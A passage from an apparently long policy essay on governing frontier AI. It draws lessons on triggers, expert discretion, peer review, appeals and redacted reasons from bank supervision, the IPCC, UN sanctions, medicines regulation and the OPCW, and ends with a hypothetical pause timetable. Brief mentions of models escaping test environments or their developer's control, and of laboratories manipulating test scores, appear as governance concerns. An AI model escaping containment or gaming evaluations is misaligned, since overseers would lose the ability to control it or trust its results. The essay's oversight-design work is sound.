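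GAO recommended that regulators consider more triggers, higher capital levels and an adjustment for each bank's risks. It did not conclude that they needed more discretion. The additional triggers would force regulators to act on risky practices before capital fell. Bad loans, for instance, gave warning one to two years ahead. A bank whose bad loans were one standard deviation above average had a 7.8 per cent chance of failing within a year, compared with 2.8 per cent for an average bank. GAO acknowledged that earlier triggers would also flag more healthy banks.

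Congress had already asked for something similar in 1991, when it told regulators to set numerical standards for loan quality and earnings. In 1994 it dropped that requirement and gave them considerable freedom over when to act, which they rarely used. After GAO's 2011 report, regulators raised the capital levels but, according to GAO, added no triggers based on other measures.

Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, at an estimated cost to the federal deposit insurance fund of $22.5 billion. Both had looked strong by the official measure, the capital ratio. At the end of 2022, the ratio for Silicon Valley Bank's parent company was 12 per cent, above the average for banks of its size. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) found that examiners had raised concerns since 2018 about both banks' access to cash and management of risk. The Federal Reserve started an informal enforcement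 action against Silicon Valley Bank in July 2022 but hadn't completed it when the bank failed. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervised Signature, took enforcement action against Signature the day before it failed.

GAO again asked for triggers based on more than capital. FDIC officials saw some merit in the idea but warned that the factors behind past crises might not matter in the next one. Many banks that failed after 2008 had lent heavily on commercial property. Silicon Valley Bank had bought long-term securities that lost value when interest rates rose, and it depended on large uninsured deposits that customers could quickly withdraw. A trigger for bad property loans would probably not have flagged Silicon Valley Bank. By February 2026 Congress had not acted on the recommendation, according to GAO, and in August the Federal Reserve was still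 reviewing its procedures.

### Examiners against a simple formula

The failures don't show whether examiners judge more accurately than a formula. Agarwal and colleagues tested this using 13,020 examinations from 1998 to early 2020. Examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The study covered banks that different examiners took turns visiting, so if some examiners were consistently stricter than others in the same state, the difference probably came from the examiners rather than the banks.

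By the study's estimate, a healthy bank that would normally be rated 2 had a 4.2 per cent chance, at each examination, of getting an unsatisfactory rating purely because of who examined it. A rating one point worse from a strict examiner led a bank to hold more capital and slow its lending for years.

Even so, the ratings predicted changes in banks' health better than a simple formula based on their accounts. This goes against the strongest claims by Meehl and Dawes and suggests that examiners learn something useful from visiting a bank. In a revised version, *Weighted Noise*, Agarwal and colleagues found that machine-learning models beat the examiners at narrow forecasts but did not reproduce their broader assessments.

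Bank examiners who used more discretion, giving ratings that differed most from what a bank's accounts would suggest, were no better at predicting trouble. Examiners also rate six aspects of a bank, and they gave about half the weight in their overall rating to the quality of its management, the most subjective of the six. Combining the six ratings with more restricted weights predicted loan performance better than the overall rating did. But the subjective part can capture a decisive fact that a formula leaves out. Before its collapse, Silicon Valley Bank received an unsatisfactory overall rating because of its management score, although examiners had rated the other five aspects satisfactory.

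Tomy (2026), an accounting scholar at the University of Chicago, is less impressed by the examiners. One finding is that their ratings predict failure only about a year ahead, which Tomy calls a low bar because simple accounting formulas can do the same. Tomy also suggests that examiners may give the worst rating only once failure is obvious.

Examiners' loyalties may also affect their ratings. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, found more bank failures in states where state supervisors were more lenient than federal ones. Tomy notes that state examiners may hesitate to be strict because they care about local credit and jobs. A national AI institute that tested its own country's models could also be tempted to be lenient.

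### Fitting a formula without a catastrophe

GAO could look for warning signs in 295 bank failures. An AI agency would have no comparable record, because no model has yet caused the kind of catastrophe that treaty drafters fear. The lack of catastrophes so far is also weak evidence that the next release will be safe. If developers released 60 frontier models that each carried a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, there would be about one chance in 22 that none of them caused one. The next model may also be unlike the earlier ones, which would make their record a poor guide to its risk.

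The agency could fit a formula to smaller incidents, such as models that break out of test environments, but nobody knows whether the same factors would predict a catastrophe. Dawes's method of adding up factors with equal weights doesn't need a record of past incidents to set the weights. But someone still has to know which factors matter and whether each one raises or lowers the risk, and for AI even that can be unclear. For example, GPT-4.5 ranked ahead of o3 on pretraining loss, although o3 is more capable.

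The lack of feedback is just as bad for the experts. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long held opposing views of expert intuition, agreed in 2009 that it deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to learn from and the experts have had a chance to learn. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained. Staff who approve a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster will almost always appear to have been right, and staff who stop a training run will never learn what the model would have done. Bank examiners don't have the problem of stopped runs, because a bank almost always stays open after an examination and researchers can see what happens next.

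Most of the patients in the psychologists' studies also had little reason to try to change a formula's answer, whereas banks and AI developers have reason to. A bank that raises capital to stay clear of a trigger becomes safer, because the capital can absorb losses, but a laboratory that manipulates a test score to stay within a limit makes nothing safer. The bank's response is useful because the trigger measures a protection. An AI agency might get a similar benefit from a rule about a laboratory's security.

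The 10 per cent advantage that Grove and colleagues found can't be carried over to AI thresholds, because most of the formulas in those studies came from data on outcomes, while the drafters of AI treaties chose figures such as 10²⁴ FLOP by judgment. An agency that applied such a figure consistently would avoid random variation between its decisions, but it would also repeat any mistake the drafters had made.

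The findings about noise are more useful, because an agency can measure noise without knowing the right answer. It could give the same evidence to two separate teams and see how often they disagree. It could also have experts rate a model's skills, safeguards and behaviour separately, then combine the ratings using weights chosen in advance. The experts could override the result if they knew of a rare, decisive fact that the formula left out.

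The bank failures suggest a different use for a fixed rule, since examiners often saw the danger but didn't act. In August 2023 the FDIC told its examiners to consider enforcement whenever a bank left a serious concern uncorrected at the end of an examination cycle, and officials later said they planned to make this step mandatory. Under that guidance, examiners would have had to consider action against Signature Bank as early as 2019. An AI treaty could similarly let experts decide whether a model is worrying, but set a fixed deadline for the laboratory to resolve the concern before a pause begins.

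## Giving reasons, peer review and appeal

If an agency lets its experts decide whether a model is worrying, it also needs a way to correct their mistakes. A laboratory that has to stop a training run will want to know why, and its government will want to know whether the staff followed the rules or gave in to pressure from a rival. Within a country, such complaints fall under administrative law, which governs how officials use their powers. A company that loses a licence can usually demand reasons, respond to them and go to court.

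Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart (2005), in *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law*, found elements of administrative law in international bodies such as the World Bank and the World Trade Organization (WTO). They traced its growth to an "accountability deficit". International officials were making more decisions that affected people and companies, while national governments and courts had little direct control over those decisions. Checks on international bodies were patchy, and those on the UN's security sanctions were minimal.

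### Four checks

Published reasons set out the evidence, the criterion the staff used and how they applied it to that evidence. A laboratory can then see what it would have to fix, and outsiders can compare the decision with earlier ones. Such comparisons were hard to make from the vague statements of WHO's emergency committees. Kingsbury and colleagues found that few international bodies gave reasons, though the world anti-doping rules required a written, reasoned decision for any measure against an athlete.

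A hearing gives the party concerned a chance to answer before the decision is final. In 1998 the WTO's appeal body ruled against an American ban on shrimp from countries that did too little to protect sea turtles, partly because the United States had given those countries no "formal opportunity to be heard". For an AI agency, a hearing is also an easy way to catch mistakes, because the laboratory may know that a test ran on the wrong version of the model.

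Lawyers can judge whether the staff listened to the laboratory, but few can judge whether a hacking test was sound. That requires outside peer review, in which experts who had no part in the finding check the evidence and perhaps repeat the tests. The reviewers normally give only advice, which the staff may reject.

An appeal goes to someone who can cancel the decision. In an appeal on procedure, the reviewer decides whether the staff followed the rules, and a laboratory that wins may get only a new decision with the same result. In an appeal on substance, the reviewer decides whether the finding was right, or whether the measure was proportionate, meaning no harsher than the danger required. An agency could lose on proportionality if it halted a whole run when a ban on copying the model would have been enough.

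### Deference, and what happens in the meantime

Reviewers also have to decide how much to trust the staff's judgment, which lawyers call deference. Their review can range from deciding the whole case afresh to overturning a finding only if no reasonable expert could have reached it.

Suppose the staff pause 100 models and 80 of them are dangerous. Judges who decide every case afresh, and are right 85 per cent of the time, would free 17 of the 20 safe models but also 12 of the dangerous ones. Judges who overturn only obvious mistakes might free 8 safe models and 1 dangerous one. Deciding afresh would therefore free 9 more safe models and 11 more dangerous ones, which is a worse result if freeing a dangerous model is the more serious mistake. Deciding afresh looks much better if the staff are usually wrong. If only 20 of the 100 models were dangerous, the same judges would free 68 safe ones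 and 3 dangerous ones. A new agency would have no record to show how often its staff were right.

Whether a pause stays in force during an appeal can matter more than the appeal's outcome. If the appeal suspends the pause, the laboratory can finish its run before the ruling. If the pause stays in force, the staff get most of what they wanted even if they lose. Courts often deal with this through interim orders, which protect one side until the case is over. Anthropic asked for one in its dispute with the US Department of War, which, according to *Anthropic vs DoW 6*, had called the company a "supply chain risk". The filings listed by Law360 include an order granting a preliminary injunction.

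### The climate panel and the glaciers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, put its 2007 assessment through extensive peer review. The assessment still said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a claim with no sound scientific basis. Reviewers had questioned the passage, but the authors did not correct it, and the panel acknowledged the mistake only in January 2010.

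That March the UN Secretary-General and the panel's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. The review did not cover the panel's scientific conclusions, according to PBS's *Review Puts U.N. Climate Panel on the Hot Seat* (2010). InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) reports that the review had a $950,000 contract and a committee of 12 experts, which met three times between May and July. Another 12 experts reviewed the draft in August, and the committee published its report on the 30th.

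The review called for an executive committee, more openness about how the panel chose its authors, and more consistent language about uncertainty. It also recommended that the editors who oversee peer review make sure authors dealt with the reviewers' main objections. The panel adopted many of the changes, including a procedure for correcting errors and a policy on conflicts of interest. It did not immediately adopt the recommendation that a chair serve for only one assessment, and Rajendra Pachauri, who had led the 2007 assessment, stayed for the next.

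The glacier mistake shows that peer review can fail even when reviewers do their job. An AI agency could require its staff to answer each serious objection in writing, and have someone outside the team check the answers before the finding goes to the council. The agency would have to work much faster than the climate panel, whose assessments take six or seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The UN's AI panel can issue briefs more quickly, but they get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. An agency with two weeks to decide would need to ask a few reviewers a narrow question, such as whether the model can break into a typical hospital network without help.

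### The Ombudsperson and the Kadi judgments

In October 2001 the UN Security Council's sanctions committee put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people associated with Al-Qaida. Governments had to freeze the assets of everyone on the list, and the European Union froze Kadi's, but nobody gave him the evidence against him. When Kingsbury and colleagues wrote about the sanctions in 2005, governments proposing a name had to justify it to the committee, but no independent body could review the committee's decision.

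The EU's highest court ruled for Kadi in September 2008. It accepted that the EU could not warn people before freezing their money, since they might move it. But it held that the EU should have told him the reasons at the time or soon afterwards, so that he could answer them and a court could review them. The judges left the freeze in force for up to three months so that the EU could fix the procedure. The UN committee then released a short summary of its reasons, and the EU passed it to Kadi but kept his money frozen. In July 2013 the court ruled for him again. This time he had seen the allegations, and most were specific enough to answer, but the EU had produced no evidence for any of them.

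The risk that European courts would stop enforcing its sanctions list led the Security Council to create an Ombudsperson in December 2009. This independent official reviews requests from people who want to be removed from the list. The Ombudsperson spends about four months gathering information from governments and two more talking to the person concerned, with possible extensions, then recommends whether to remove the name. The recommendation depends on whether there is a reasonable and credible basis for the listing today, so someone who has cut all ties with a terrorist group can be removed even if the original decision was correct. A laboratory that had fixed its safeguards would likewise want to be judged on their current state.

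At first, any one member of the committee could block a recommendation to remove a name. Since June 2011, the name has come off after 60 days unless all 15 members agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the Security Council. In the office's first decade, the committee never used either route to defeat a recommendation, and roughly two-thirds of completed cases ended in removal. Kadi's name came off the list in October 2012, 11 years after it was added.

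This voting rule is probably the part of this case most useful to an AI agency. A powerful government can still fight a recommendation, but it has to do so openly and cannot win just by withholding its consent. The eight-month timetable is much less suitable. That is a long time for a person with frozen assets, and it would span several generations of AI models.

### A second opinion on a medicine

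The European Medicines Agency has a faster procedure. Its committee of national experts advises the European Commission on whether to approve a new medicine. Under the EU's 2004 medicines regulation, a company that disagrees with the committee's opinion has 15 days to ask for a re-examination and 60 days from receiving the opinion to submit detailed grounds. The committee then has another 60 days to reconsider its opinion. Different members lead the second assessment, and the company may ask the committee to consult a group of outside specialists. The company can't submit new data, which keeps the procedure from becoming a second application.

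In July 2024 the committee advised against lecanemab, a medicine that slightly slows early Alzheimer's disease but can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. The company, Eisai, asked for a re-examination. In November the committee recommended approval for a smaller group that excluded patients with two copies of a gene variant that raises the risk of these side effects. In the main trial, 12.6 per cent of all patients who took the medicine had swelling, compared with 8.9 per cent of those in the smaller group. The Commission approved lecanemab for that group in April 2025.

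The re-examination took 16 weeks and led to an outcome between approval and refusal, based on the same trial. An AI laboratory might similarly persuade the agency to allow a model for vetted hospitals but not for the public. One weakness is that most of the people who vote the second time also voted the first time and may not want to admit a mistake. But the process is quick partly because they already know the evidence. The medicine also stays off the market during the re-examination, so the company has a strong reason to meet its deadlines.

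### The inspectors who disagreed about Douma

In April 2018 an attack killed dozens of people in Douma, a town near Damascus. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the Chemical Weapons Convention, reported in March 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine. Their mandate did not allow them to name a culprit.

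Two months later, an internal paper leaked in which Ian Henderson, an engineer who had worked for the OPCW, argued that the two gas cylinders found in Douma had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. Only the Syrian government and its allies were flying aircraft over the town, so the argument implied that rebels had staged the attack. In another leaked document, a second inspector complained that managers had misleadingly edited an early draft. Russia and Syria used both documents to attack the whole report.

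The Director-General, Fernando Arias, ordered an inquiry into the leaks. It concluded in February 2020 that the two men had breached confidentiality, and Arias said the evidence did not support their views. But the inquiry dealt with who had leaked documents and did not test the engineering argument. In January 2023 a separate OPCW team, mandated to identify those responsible, published a detailed report. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, killing 43 people, and explained why the evidence did not fit a staged scene.

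The later report is the better answer to Henderson, and it supports the inspectors' original finding. But it came nearly four years after that finding, when many people had already taken a side. Publishing a summary of the disagreement in 2019, with the reasons for rejecting Henderson's calculations, would have made the leak far less damaging, though it would not have satisfied Russia. An AI agency will have dissenters too, as the chemists' ratings of Mythos 5.1 suggest. The agency could let them attach a written opinion to a finding and send that opinion directly to the peer reviewers.

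Officials sometimes need a way to appeal as much as laboratories do. In 2002 the OPCW's member states dismissed its first Director-General, José Bustani, after confrontations with the United States over inspections. Kingsbury and colleagues note that an international employment tribunal upheld parts of his complaint in July 2003. He won compensation, but by then his successor had been in office for a year.

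### Reasons that the agency can't publish

A full explanation of why a model is dangerous might contain the virus design it produced or the question that got past its safeguards, or reveal how the laboratory trains its models. National laws often relax the usual checks where security is at stake, and Kingsbury and colleagues urge care in deciding how far to copy those exceptions internationally. If an AI agency copied them in full, almost no important finding would be reviewed.

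The agency's staff can usually give the laboratory complete reasons, because it already has the model and knows its own methods. They mainly have to hide details from rival laboratories, other governments and the public.

The simplest solution is for the staff to publish their reasons with the dangerous parts blacked out. Anthropic already publishes redacted risk reports, and Amodei (2026) links to one from August in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An agency's staff would also be tempted to black out the weak parts of an argument along with the dangerous ones, so someone outside the team that made the finding should decide what to remove. Even a heavily redacted document could state the criterion, how confident the staff were,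 whether anyone dissented and what evidence would have changed the result.

Reviewers with permission to read secret material could see the rest and publish only their conclusions. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Amodei's company has begun working with outside evaluators who have employee-like access. This is a possible model, although evaluators who work inside one company for years may come to see things its way. To reassure rival governments without giving them the laboratory's code, a panel of reviewers from several countries could run its tests at the laboratory and leave with a one-page verdict.

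Sometimes the staff must keep evidence from the laboratory because it came from a whistleblower or an intelligence service. British courts handle comparable cases in closed hearings. A lawyer with security clearance, called a special advocate, sees the secret evidence and challenges it on behalf of the person concerned, but generally can't discuss it with them afterwards. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2009, in a case about terrorism suspects held in Britain, that people must still learn enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions. A laboratory told only that "a source" considered its model dangerous could hardly do so, but if it were told that the source had described an escape from a particular test environment in March, it could produce the records. An agency could allow a short pause based on closed evidence, but require evidence that the laboratory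 can answer before making the pause permanent.

### The court test in Anthropic's draft bill

A recent American order was subject to almost no check. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes a secret letter that came without warning. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it could not separate foreigners from its other users quickly enough to be sure of complying. Just Security found no clear reason why the government had chosen these models. Two critics cited in R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* warned that unexplained orders would lead companies to hold back new models.

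Four months later, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The thresholds are fixed numbers, but someone would have to predict whether a model would reach them, because the harm wouldn't have happened yet.

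Under the draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal judge for an order blocking a model and make its own case. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the outside evaluators who had examined the model. The court would also have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

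Critics also complained that evaluators could certify themselves and be paid by the laboratories, though they would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Another complaint was that the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks. Hashim considered the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July, but praised its provisions on security, on models that escape containment and on automated AI research.

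Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's dealings with the federal government, replied that the company wanted courts to be able to act quickly in an emergency, much as they can with dangerous workplaces. He argued that the power to halt a model needs safeguards against abuse, but conceded that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". The damage figures came from existing California law, and he was open to reconsidering them. He also promised to rewrite the section on state laws.

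Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, took up the comparison with workplaces, noting that under American safety law a court can order an employer to remove an imminent danger before the employer has heard about the case. He wanted a similar rule for AI, under which the government could block a model first and the company could then quickly challenge the order. He thought a formal procedure like this would also be better than another surprise letter.

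Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved after what happened in June. But a judge can protect a company just as well by reviewing a block within a few days of its start. If the government must win in court first, the model stays in use while the court studies evidence it is probably seeing for the first time. Refusing all deference makes this worse, because it gives up the main advantage of having experts examine the model. The test might suit a permanent ban, which leaves time for a full case. If it were the only way to stop an imminent danger, it would probably work too late or not at all.

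### One contested finding, day by day

Suppose that on day 25 of the 52-day run, the imaginary laboratory reports its model's hacking skill and the Director-General orders a pause. The invented timetable below leaves time for all four checks.

| Days after the report | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | Provisional pause; the laboratory saves a copy of the model |
| 2 | Full reasons to the laboratory, a redacted version to the council and the public |
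| 7 | Hearing, with a written reply from the laboratory |
| 14 | Three cleared reviewers repeat the main tests and report |
| 21 | The council ends, narrows or extends the pause |
| 42 | A standing tribunal rules on an appeal |

The run had 27 days left. Without a pause, the council would have only six days to stop it, and the tribunal would rule 15 days after the run ended. The laboratory's chips add about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations to the run each day, more than the MIRI draft would allow for an entire run. If an appeal suspends the pause, the agency is therefore in almost the same position as if it had lost.

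If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, a pause that idles 50,000 chips costs the laboratory $2.4 million a day, or about $50 million by the time the council decides and $101 million by the end of the appeal. The laboratory could reduce the loss by using the chips for other permitted work, and it could resume from the saved copy, but it would still be six weeks behind its competitors.

Whether the delay is worth it depends on the danger. If the worst outcome is $1 billion in damage, the minimum in Anthropic's bill, a pause that costs $101 million pays for itself only if it lowers the chance of that damage by at least 10 percentage points. If the model could cause $100 billion in damage, a reduction of about one in 1,000 is enough. Staff could rarely estimate such a small probability with confidence, which is a reason to keep the first pause short.

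Deadlines work best when they bind the side that gains from delay. While the run is stopped, that side is usually the staff, so the pause should end automatically if they give no reasons by day 2 or if the reviewers have not reported by day 14. The pause should continue for as long as the laboratory withholds the model from the reviewers, because otherwise the laboratory could end it by making them miss their deadline.

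The council also needs a default outcome, because a divided council may never vote. The treaty could let the peer reviewers' conclusion stand unless the council votes to overturn it, much as the Ombudsperson's recommendations do. A government could still protect its own laboratory, but only by persuading others to reject a published finding. Like the IAEA's Board, the council would keep the political decisions, including whether a proven danger justifies a permanent ban.

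The appeal can be narrow if the earlier steps have worked. The tribunal would check that the staff gave usable reasons, that the laboratory had a fair chance to answer and that no obvious mistake remained. It would not run the hacking tests a third time. If the peer reviewers disagreed among themselves, or the council had overruled them, the tribunal would have less reason to defer and should look at the evidence more closely. It might then need longer than three weeks, and each extra day would cost the laboratory $2.4 million.
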